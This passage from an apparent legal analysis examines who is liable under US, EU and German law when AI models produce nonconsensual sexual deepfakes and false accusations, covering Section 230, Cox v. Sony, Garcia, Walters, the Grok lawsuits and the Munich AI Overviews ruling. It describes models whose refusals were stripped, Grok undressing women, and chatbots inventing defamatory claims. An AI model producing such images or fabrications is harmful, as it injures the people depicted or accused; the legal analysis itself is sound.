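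This is the best precedent the women have, since an image host does essentially the same thing, taking a short request and generating the rest. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the plaintiffs later lost. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that they had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements. On 11 June, Seeborg held that a suit over false statements that led people to buy shares falls under federal securities law, which bars such claims under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason in July. These rulings do not undo Seeborg's reading of Section 230, and the women would not face the same problem. Arguing that the host made the images should also help them establish liability.

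On the same day as the March ruling in Bouck, Seeborg dismissed a second case about penny-stock scams, the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Financial professionals had complained that Meta's algorithms spread ads falsely showing them endorsing the stocks. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta from liability for distributing the ads because the scammers alone had written them, whereas his ruling in Bouck left Meta open to liability for writing a scammer's ad. He allowed the Suddeth plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

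The Third Circuit has held that Section 230 does not protect all distribution of other people's content. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), TikTok's recommendation system had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, and she died attempting it. Other people had made the video, but the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. It revived her mother's lawsuit and returned it to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was liable. If recommending an existing video counts as a company's own speech, generating a new picture surely does. The older view that Section 230 protects recommendations still prevails elsewhere. The Second Circuit protected Facebook's recommendation algorithms in 2019, and Suddeth follows the same approach.

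Crowell & Moring lists Ryan v. X Corp., also from the Northern District of California, as the ruling in favor of immunity. In December 2024, at the dismissal stage, the court held that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate users' content. That is reassuring for a host that wants to add an automatic filter, but it is little help to a host whose model made the picture, because Ryan did not involve AI-generated content.

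Companies may have noticed that Section 230 is becoming a less reliable defence for AI output. The defendants in Garcia and Walters, two chatbot lawsuits that centred on other questions, did not base their defence on it. Jonathan Blavin, one of the platforms' lawyers in California v. Meta, co-wrote an article acknowledging that judges have become more reluctant to dismiss cases early when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss an activist's defamation suit over AI output. The judge left the most novel issues for later, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

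### The host, the relay and the app

The host in the example ran the model, so on Seeborg's reasoning it created the images, and Section 230 should not protect it from the women's claims. This holds even though a stranger removed the refusals, because the host chose to run the altered version. The developer and the modifier each made their own weights, so they cannot say that the weights came from somebody else. Their better defences are that they were not at fault or did not cause the harm.

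The relay has a stronger claim to protection than the host. It passed on a picture that came from the host's machines, so the picture is information from "another" provider. The women's best argument against the host, that it created the images, therefore supports the relay. Even if a court held that the images were entirely the user's content, the relay would still be passing on someone else's information.

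A relay can still lose this protection in the way Accusearch did. That company took customers' orders, sent them to outside researchers, paid for the results and resold them, which is roughly how a relay works. But Accusearch was soliciting confidential phone records, whereas most of what passes through a general-purpose relay is presumably lawful. A relay that offered a service called "undress" and paid a host to supply it would look much more like Accusearch.

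In Doe v. City of Warwick (2025), a federal court in Rhode Island denied immunity to a service that passed anonymous tips to the police without reading or editing them. It reasoned in part that a service that never reviews anything is not acting as a publisher. Goldman calls this clearly wrong, and the statute supports him, because its definitions expressly include internet access services and software that transmits or forwards content. A relay should still be ready for a plaintiff to cite the case.

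Whether Section 230 protects the app depends on what the app adds. If it passes the user's words to the relay unchanged and displays the result, it can make the same argument as the relay. But many apps rewrite prompts, because a longer description tends to produce a better picture. Adding "sharp focus, natural light" contributes nothing unlawful. If the user writes "make her look good at the beach" and the app turns this into a detailed request for a nude, the app has supplied the unlawful part. The same is true of a button marked "remove clothes", which is far more like the compulsory questions in Roommates.com than the open comment box. The app's developers may have written the added words months before anyone used the app, and the women will find them in its code or logs.

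Companies that fill several roles need a separate answer for each. X hosts posts that users wrote and also publishes Grok's replies to them. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) argues that this combination makes Section 230 less straightforward to apply. X could also argue that Grok's pictures came from "another" provider, its sister company xAI, but a judge might be skeptical.

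### Repositories and the EZ Lynk case

The repository distributed a modified tool that someone else later used to make the women's pictures, but it never handled the pictures themselves. The closest precedent for distributing such a tool involves cars.

EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port, along with a phone app and online storage. Outside technicians wrote software called "tunes" and uploaded it to the storage, and drivers downloaded it to reprogram their cars. Many of these were "delete tunes", which disable emissions controls. The US government sued EZ Lynk in 2021 under the Clean Air Act, which bans devices that defeat such controls. In March 2024 the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, ruling that third parties had created the tunes and EZ Lynk had only made them available.

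In August 2025 the Second Circuit reversed that decision because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk did much more. According to the government, EZ Lynk worked with one maker of delete tunes about two years before its system went on sale in 2016, previewed a later version for the same firm, and collaborated with a second maker. EZ Lynk and the first firm also ran a Facebook support group, where hundreds of posts mentioned deleting emissions controls and EZ Lynk's representatives "liked" some of them. People also reported in posts there that EZ Lynk's support staff had helped drivers who planned to disable their emissions controls. The court held that one could reasonably infer from these allegations that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers and ensured that their products would work on its system.

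The judges stressed that the evidence might later refute these allegations. The case has since returned to the trial court, where the government is seeking data on at least 100,000 people who used or bought the product, according to PPC Land's *DOJ demands Apple, Google and Amazon unmask 100,000 car app users*.

Goldman objects that app stores routinely do what EZ Lynk did. They publish technical specifications, review submissions and work with developers so that apps run properly, and he worries that plaintiffs will use the ruling against all of them. EPIC, a privacy organisation that welcomed the decision, says in *Sanity Prevails* that it leaves many of the important Section 230 questions open. Goldman is right that the court's reasoning has no obvious limit. Still, few app stores run a help forum jointly with the makers of illegal software, and courts haven't begun treating all app stores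 as co-authors. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge held that Section 230 barred a suit over scam apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

To claim Section 230 protection, a repository must first show that model weights are "information". The Second Circuit left open whether software qualifies, but noted that the Third Circuit had protected AOL from claims over a hacker's program in 2003 and that the Ninth Circuit had protected Apple from claims over a malicious app in 2024. A brief by technology groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, CCIA (2025), argues that the statute's words "any information" include computer code. If code counts, then weights, which are files of numbers, probably do too.

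A repository that stores uploads, makes them searchable and counts downloads therefore has a good defence against claims over the 80 images. It is arguably in a better position than EZ Lynk, because a delete tune exists to do something unlawful, while a model without refusals has many lawful uses. The defence weakens if the repository pays people to remove refusals, works with them before they publish, or helps visitors who say they want sexual pictures of real women. It largely disappears for pictures that visitors make by running the model on the repository's own machines, because the repository is then the inference host.

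### Losing the first motion

A company normally raises Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, before the two sides exchange evidence. It wins at that stage only if the complaint itself shows that the defence applies. California v. Meta was about what happens when the judge denies the motion.

Thousands of plaintiffs sued Meta and other companies, alleging that their platforms addict children. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately. A party ordinarily has to wait for the final judgment, but a narrow exception allows an immediate appeal of a ruling that settles a question conclusively, is separate from the merits, and could not be effectively reviewed later.

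On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company the right to avoid a trial, so an appeals court can correct any error by the trial judge afterwards. Meta had relied on the statute's words that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but the judges read them as overriding such laws. The trial judge's ruling also failed the other tests for an appeal before trial, since the judge was willing to reconsider it and the defence depended on the details of each claim. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 lawsuits went ahead without any ruling on whether Section 230 covers them.

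Critics think the Ninth Circuit's ruling severely weakens Section 230. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the statute's main benefit was sparing companies a long lawsuit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that Meta can afford to defend itself but most services cannot, so they will be tempted to take down lawful speech.

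The criticism is a little overstated, because services can still win at the first stage, as Meta did in Suddeth. But generative AI companies are less likely to. Forrest and Bouck both survived that stage because the parties disputed what the software had contributed, and a judge usually can't resolve that from the complaint.

A host that loses the motion has to hand over prompts, logs and internal messages about why it chose an unrestricted model, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court will consider its Section 230 defence. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but the judge in Meta's case had already refused such a request. A host with €20 million in turnover may well settle a claim that it would eventually have won.

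The rule does not yet apply everywhere. The Ninth Circuit found only one other appeals court that had directly decided the question, the Tenth Circuit, which reached the same answer in 2016. The rule binds xAI in the California class action. But in Texas, where St. Clair's case has gone and where the women would sue the relay, a company that loses its Section 230 motion can still ask the Fifth Circuit to hear an immediate appeal.

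## Proving fault under United States law

Even if a court rejects a host's Section 230 defence, the women suing the host must still prove that it committed a wrong, that it had any state of mind the wrong requires, and that it caused their harm.

Plaintiffs need to choose the right claim. In Lake v. Wal-Mart (1998), two women alleged that a photo of them naked in the shower had leaked from a shop's photo lab and circulated in their community. Minnesota's Supreme Court recognised three privacy claims in that case: prying into someone's private life, using her name or likeness for one's own benefit, and publicising private facts. It refused to recognise a fourth, for showing someone to the public in a false light. A fake nude fits that fourth claim best, since it reveals no fact about anybody. The Minnesota woman would probably sue over the use of her likeness instead, or under a 2023 state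 law against sharing sexual deepfakes.

The host will answer that it didn't share the pictures, because it sent them to only one customer, and that if anyone showed them to the public, the Englishman did. Her lawyers can therefore argue that the host is responsible for helping him, or look for a wrong that the host itself committed.

### Supplying the means for someone else's wrong

The Supreme Court's modern cases on liability for other people's copyright infringement begin with a suit by film studios against Sony, whose Betamax video recorder people used to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Court held 5–4 that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. The children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that he was glad for families to record his show,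 law professor Ochoa recalls in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*.

Grokster (2005) involved file-sharing software that people could use lawfully but mostly used to copy music and films illegally. The Court held the distributors liable because other evidence showed that they wanted people to infringe copyright. They had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising revenue rose as people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filtering would not have been enough by itself.

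In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided an Islamic State attack. A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued the companies under a statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to terrorism. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts. But the Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated Islamic State much as they treated other users. Courts weigh the defendant's knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show only slight or remote help needs stronger evidence of intent.

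Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion left open the possibility of holding suppliers liable if they provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case about a company that sold morphine by mail order to a doctor who was supplying addicts. Plaintiffs suing over an unrestricted model will quote that passage.

### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing pirated music. Cox's 13-step policy began with polite requests. According to Ochoa, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, slightly under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

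On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. For half a century, lower courts had held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas, writing for seven justices, recognised only two routes to liability. The first is inducement, where a company actively encourages infringement through specific acts. The second is providing a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox sold ordinary internet access and had sent its customers warnings, so neither route applied, whatever it knew about particular accounts.

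Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, a court can sometimes infer intent when a company knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead. In her view, Cox did not know enough because a notice identified a household's connection, not the person using it, who might have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Ochoa prefers her approach. He also objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony had no further dealings with its customers after selling them a recorder, whereas Cox kept serving people it had been told were infringing.

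The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that it will also become harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Music publishers suing Anthropic have already dropped claims based on its users' infringement, according to AI Musicpreneur. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that in July the image company Midjourney asked a court to reject a similar claim by film and television studios, arguing that nothing showed it had encouraged users to infringe. But *The Cox Shock*, a guest post on Goldman's blog, reports that a California court distinguished the Cox ruling within six days, in a case against Twitter, because Cox had discouraged infringement.

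### Advertising "no refusals"

If the host advertises its model with the words "no refusals", a plaintiff would call that inducement and cite Kalem (1911). In that case, a company filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and advertised the film to theatres. The Supreme Court held the company liable for the theatres' showings because its advertisements had invited them. The plaintiff would add that the people most likely to want a model without refusals are those whose requests other models have refused, much as Grokster sought former Napster users.

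The host would answer that models also refuse requests from novelists, security researchers and people with embarrassing medical questions. The phrase "no refusals" doesn't specify an unlawful use, whereas the film company's advertisements named the story it had copied.

If the slogan is the only evidence, the host has the better argument, but it rarely will be. An app would have done almost exactly what Grokster did with Napster's users if, in January 2026, it had bought advertisements aimed at people complaining that Grok would no longer undress women. Sample pictures of celebrities or a helpful reply from customer support could be similarly damaging. The slogan itself also hurts the host, because it advertises that the host gives no warnings, whereas Cox could point to the warnings it gave.

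An unrestricted general model is very unlikely to count as "tailored", because it can also write software and translate letters. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) makes this argument for AI tools in general, provided that the company does not market, design or steer them toward infringement. Publishers Weekly, however, has raised the possibility that building a system to produce text indistinguishable from an author's might itself be tailoring. That reading would cover both restricted and unrestricted models, and it is hard to reconcile with Thomas's definition.

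Much depends on how a court defines the service. If an app has a page whose only button undresses the person in a photograph, a plaintiff will argue that this page is the service. The app's owner will reply that adults may lawfully use it on pictures of themselves, and the plaintiff will ask how many customers used it that way.

All of this is copyright law, but the women's main complaint is about privacy. Thomas relied on the absence of any mention of secondary liability in the Copyright Act and on copyright's historic links with patent law. For other wrongs, many state courts apply an older rule, under which a person who knows that someone is committing a wrong and gives substantial help is also liable. That rule is closer to Taamneh and to Sotomayor's opinion. It is less favorable to the host, which receives a woman's photograph along with a request to undress her, whereas Cox saw only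 that someone in a house had shared a song.

The host's machines receive the request, and unless an employee reads it or a filter flags it, the company can say that nobody there knew about it. The women's best evidence would therefore be that the host had ignored earlier complaints about the same account.

Copyright could still help a woman who took the source photograph herself, because she owns the copyright and the fake is an unauthorised adaptation. The Congressional Research Service puts statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But she can generally get those damages only if she registered the photograph before the infringement began, and hardly anyone registers a selfie.

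She could also try vicarious liability, which Cox did not change. It applies to a company that had the power to stop the infringement and profited directly from it, even if the company did not know about it. The appeals court had cleared Cox on this point because its customers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. An app that charges per image would find that defence harder to use.

### Negligence and defective design

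The women can also argue that the service itself was unsafe. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that the host owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their harm. A product liability claim concerns the design instead. Baldocchi, discussing the suits against xAI, writes that a plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in the injury. The jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers.

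The best-known AI case of this kind is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for negligence and defective design, among other claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas that the characters expressed.

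Garcia also sued Google, which did not run the app. Two former Google engineers had founded Character.AI. Garcia alleged that its chatbot grew out of their work at Google, and that Google supplied the computing power and knew of the dangers from its own research. A company that supplies a non-defective component is not normally liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue Google for playing such a part, and also for aiding and abetting.

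In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide whether she could have proved a design defect. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, writes that the court resolved the case as a design defect, but Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove one.

An unrestricted model makes part of a design-defect case easier to prove. Many states require the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible, and the original model, with its refusals intact, is that design. This weakens the position of the modifier and of a host that chose the altered version, but it helps the original developer. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable to a worker whose employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The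 same court later held that a maker may still have to warn about alterations it can foresee. A developer that publishes weights for strangers is also much less involved in the finished app than Google allegedly was with Character.AI.

The host will blame the Englishman, who chose the women and asked for the pictures. Someone else's deliberate wrong can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that wrong is what made the design unsafe. In March 2026 the White House proposed stopping states from holding developers responsible for other people's illegal uses of their models. Tran explains that the proposal would preserve state consumer-protection and child-safety laws, and that it is often unclear where a model's design ends and a user's conduct begins. A host that removed the refusals, or paid someone to do so, would have trouble arguing that the result was purely the user's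 conduct.

The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle. Product liability law developed around bodily injury and property damage, and many states limit compensation for distress without physical injury. Setzer died, while the women in the example suffered humiliation, fear and perhaps lost work. The plaintiffs suing over Grok will face the same problem with their design claims, which is one reason to plead privacy claims as well.

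### Free speech as a defence

Character.AI's main defence in Garcia was the First Amendment, which can block a damages claim as well as a criminal law. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that it could rely on its users' rights, but she was not ready to treat the output as speech. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model behind a chatbot.)

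Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her reasoning, and other judges may well disagree with it. People have a right to read many things, and it isn't obvious that they lose that right when software wrote the text.

A host can lose a lawsuit even if the model's output counts as speech. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. Few companies will concede that again, but a plaintiff can try to prove the same intent from a host's marketing and internal messages.

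The defence is weaker for the 80 images than for general text. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, because of the harm to the people shown. That case involved real images, so a defendant could argue that a fake exposes nothing private and that satirists use fake pictures too. This argument is reasonable for a crude cartoon of a senator but very weak for a realistic nude of a private citizen.

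### Defamation

The user also had the model accuse a woman of a crime. To win a defamation claim, she must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else and was at fault. If she is a private citizen, she usually has to prove only carelessness, but if she is a public figure, she must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A model has no knowledge or doubts in the legal sense, so she must prove that someone at the company had them.

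Walters v. OpenAI shows how hard such a case can be to win. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon realised the claim was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and had responded that it could not open the document. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, given its work to reduce errors, or that anyone there knew the claim was false. Walters also admitted that the claim had caused him no losses.

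The woman in the example has a stronger case on most of these points. If the Englishman posts the accusation, its readers will see no warning. She is a private citizen and may be able to show that she lost work. If the host put an altered model online without testing it, the host cannot claim to have worked on reducing errors.

Her difficulty is that the Englishman, unlike Riehl, asked for a lie. He knew the text was false, so sending it to him deceived nobody, and the damage came from his decision to post it. She would have to show that the host should have expected him to post it, and her claim would then be much like the claims about helping a wrongdoer. Her case would be much simpler if a stranger had asked the same model an innocent question about her and received the accusation.

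### Promises of safety

State attorneys general can avoid many of these problems by suing a company for misleading its own customers. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon separately sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX and X Corp., under their consumer-protection statutes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*, calls them the first state lawsuits over the images. The city of Baltimore had sued in March, claiming that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

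The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses the companies of promoting the safety of X and Grok while failing to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people without consent. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, adds that they knowingly designed the product without obviously necessary safeguards. To prove deception, the states do not have to show which user made which picture, because the claim is about what the companies themselves said.

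Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, as Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, says the company misled millions of Virginians with X accounts. If a court counted each misled account holder as one violation, a million account holders would put the maximum at $2.5 billion. A court could instead count far fewer violations, such as one per misleading statement.

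The states' case has some tension. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes Virginia's complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", which xAI marketed as "spicy mode". The companies may reply that they cannot have concealed something they advertised. The states can fairly answer that a person may know that Grok makes adult pictures without knowing that strangers can use it to undress her in pictures.

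A service that openly promises no safeguards largely avoids liability for deception, because its customers get what it described. But few services are so consistent. An app may advertise "no limits" on its front page while its terms claim that it blocks images of real people, perhaps to satisfy a payment company. That claim is a promise, which a state can test by opening a free account and uploading a photograph of a real person.

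A company that advertises honestly can still face a claim of unfairness. Federal law forbids business practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury, and many states have similar rules. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the defendant's website created and delivered cheques for users without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on other people's money. The Ninth Circuit held the company responsible for the injury because it had made the cheques, even though its users had typed in the details.

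This is probably the most useful precedent against an openly unrestricted image service. The account holders had no way to avoid the harm because they had never used the website, just as the women never used the app. But only the Federal Trade Commission can sue under the federal provision, so the women would have to persuade it, or a state, to act.

### Federal crimes

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so a prosecutor can start with what the defendant did and knew. The table shows the offences most relevant to sexual images. The first two come from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which has further conditions, including an exception for adult images that are a matter of public concern.

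| Offence | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | Publishing it online without consent | Knowing publication, plus either intent to harm or actual harm |
| Sexual deepfake of a minor | Publishing it online | Knowing publication, with intent to humiliate, harass, degrade or abuse the child or to arouse someone sexually |
| Sexually explicit image altered to show an identifiable child | Distributing it, or producing it in order to distribute it | Knowledge of what the image shows, including that the person is a minor |
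| Aiding another person's federal crime | Helping that person commit it | Knowledge of the crime in advance and intent to help it succeed |

The TAKE IT DOWN offences cover publishing and threats to publish, so they don't cover making a picture of an adult and keeping it. It is unclear whether a host "publishes" a picture by sending it only to the customer who asked for it. Grok's replies on X are a clearer case of publishing, since anyone could see them.

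Knowledge is harder to prove against a company whose machines produce thousands of pictures that no employee looks at. A company can be guilty through the acts of an employee who is doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit, but some employee normally has to have the required knowledge. Being generally aware that some customers misuse the service is not the same as knowing about a particular picture. A complaint that includes the picture can provide that knowledge, as can a filter's alert that an employee has read.

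A company cannot avoid guilt by deliberately staying ignorant. The Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in Global-Tech (2011), a patent case, borrowing the idea from criminal law. As Ochoa explains, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness do not meet this test. A host is therefore not wilfully blind merely because it has never kept logs, for reasons of privacy or cost. It very likely would be if it received three reports of one account making sexual images of children, believed them, and then switched off logging for that account.

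## Deciding whether European and British law protects the service

The German women will probably sue the Dutch host in Germany, where Section 230 does not apply. The host will instead claim the hosting exemption and two related ones in the EU's Digital Services Act.

These exemptions protect companies less than Section 230 does. Even if a company is exempt and owes no damages, a court can still order it to end an infringement or prevent a new one. To hold a non-exempt company liable, the women still have to show that it broke national law or another EU rule.

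The host also can't use the exemptions unless the Act applies to it. If its only customer is the relay in Texas, it may have no EU users and so no exemption to claim. Suppose it also sells to customers in the Netherlands and Germany.

### What the Digital Services Act protects

The Act protects three activities. A "mere conduit" carries user-provided information across a network or gives users access to one, as internet providers do. It keeps its exemption even if it knows the information is illegal, provided it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. "Caching" means automatically storing temporary copies so that the service can deliver the same information to other users more efficiently. The service must leave the copies unaltered and remove them promptly once it learns the original is gone.

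"Hosting" means storing information that a user provided, at that user's request. A hosting service loses its exemption from liability if it knows of illegal content and does not act quickly. For damages claims, knowing of facts that made the illegality obvious is enough.

A hosting service can also lose the exemption by playing too active a role. In YouTube and Cyando (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that video and file-sharing platforms are exempt unless their role gives them knowledge of the uploaded content or control over it. According to the preamble to the Digital Services Act, no exemption covers information the service itself provides, or a service that deliberately works with its users to break the law. One sign of this is openly presenting the service as suited to illegal purposes. The slogan "undress anyone" does that, while "no refusals" falls some way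 short of it.

Finally, the Act bars EU countries from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything they carry or store. A court can order a host to block a particular image, but not to search all its traffic for wrongdoing. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that when rules depend on knowledge, a company can plausibly claim ignorance if it barely monitors, but not if it monitors carefully. The Act is meant to reduce this problem by letting a service keep its exemption when it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. But whatever the service finds still counts as knowledge, so it still has a reason not to look.

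### Is the output "provided by" the user?

The Englishman clearly provided the prompts and the women's photographs. If the host stores them in his account history, it is hosting them. The 80 images are harder to classify, and scholars disagree about services that generate content.

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that people who prompt a model request information and can hardly be said to provide it. On that view, the hosting exemption does not cover the output. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and the customised chatbots that users build. They also think it works as a search engine, which they classify as a kind of hosting. They want ChatGPT to face the Act's strictest duties, which can apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in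 the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million such users in the six months to September 2025.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the exemption applies to particular pieces of information. A company can have all the duties of a hosting service and still be liable for what its model adds. Hacker and his colleagues have the better argument about the 80 images because the host's machines supplied the nudity, which is also why Section 230 should not protect the host. Whether the exemption covers the false accusation again depends on how much of it the user wrote.

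The relay will argue that it is a mere conduit, since it passes on prompts and answers much as an internet provider passes on web pages. This is plausible if it sends each request unaltered to the model the customer named, but much less so if it picks the model, adds standing instructions or filters the answers, because a conduit may not choose the recipient or change the content. A relay that saves answers and reuses them for identical requests could try the caching exemption. Both exemptions cover only information provided by a user of the relay, so for the images the relay would have to argue that the host is one of its users. The Act defines users broadly enough to make this arguable, but a court may well decide that the relay is selling access to a model rather than carrying messages.

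The repository has the strongest claim to the hosting exemption, because other people provide the weights and ask it to store them. An app is also hosting when its customers upload pictures to a public gallery, but it has a weaker claim for pictures that it orders from a relay and displays under its own brand. The developer and the modifier have no claim, since each supplied its own weights.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

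The fullest European decision on generated text concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, the overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, described how the supposed scam worked and included advice for readers on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

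The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google told them it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time the court ruled, the overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements. German law distinguishes people who cause an infringement directly from people who contribute to someone else's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts had treated search engines as contributors, which made them liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement. The Munich court treated Google as a direct infringer because the overview answered the question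 in its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

Google cited earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice that spared search engines from checking every result. The Munich judges replied that those decisions rested on people's need for search engines to find anything online, whereas people can manage without an AI summary. Google also argued that users know they should check an AI answer against its sources. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, for which the publisher is liable even if the article inside would correct it. Without this liability, the court added, the injured company might have nobody to sue, because the websites Google drew on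 never made the claims. The court also refused Google the hosting exemption because Google had done more than host content.

The ruling has limits that matter to the women. It is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and other courts need not follow it. The publisher only had to show that its facts were credible, not prove them fully. This type of order does not require fault. Google must stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the court awarded no damages. The judges did not decide whether Google had to check its statements before anyone complained, because the publisher had already complained.

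Four days later, a Berlin court took a more lenient view of the same feature. A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands beside cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court did not treat this as Google's own use of the trademarks, partly because each statement linked to a matching search result. Another law firm's paper, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach and warns that the Munich one could encourage companies to suppress too much. SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions are compatible, and that seems right, since the Berlin overview repeated information from its sources while the Munich one contained invented facts. The Berlin ruling does little to help an image host, because a fake nude has no source page that already shows it.

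### Would the Munich ruling cover a relay?

Part of the court's reasoning favours a relay, because Google controlled its AI and the algorithms behind it, while a relay that resells another company's model controls neither. But the court also mentioned the choice to offer the AI, and a relay does make that choice. German courts also consider whether reasonable users would think a company had adopted the content as its own, so a relay that names the model and its operator is in a better position than one that sells the service as "our AI".

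The relay would probably count as a contributor, meaning anyone who knowingly helps to cause an infringement and has the legal power to prevent it. The relay would have to act once the women told it about a clear infringement, and a court could order it to stop passing on such images.

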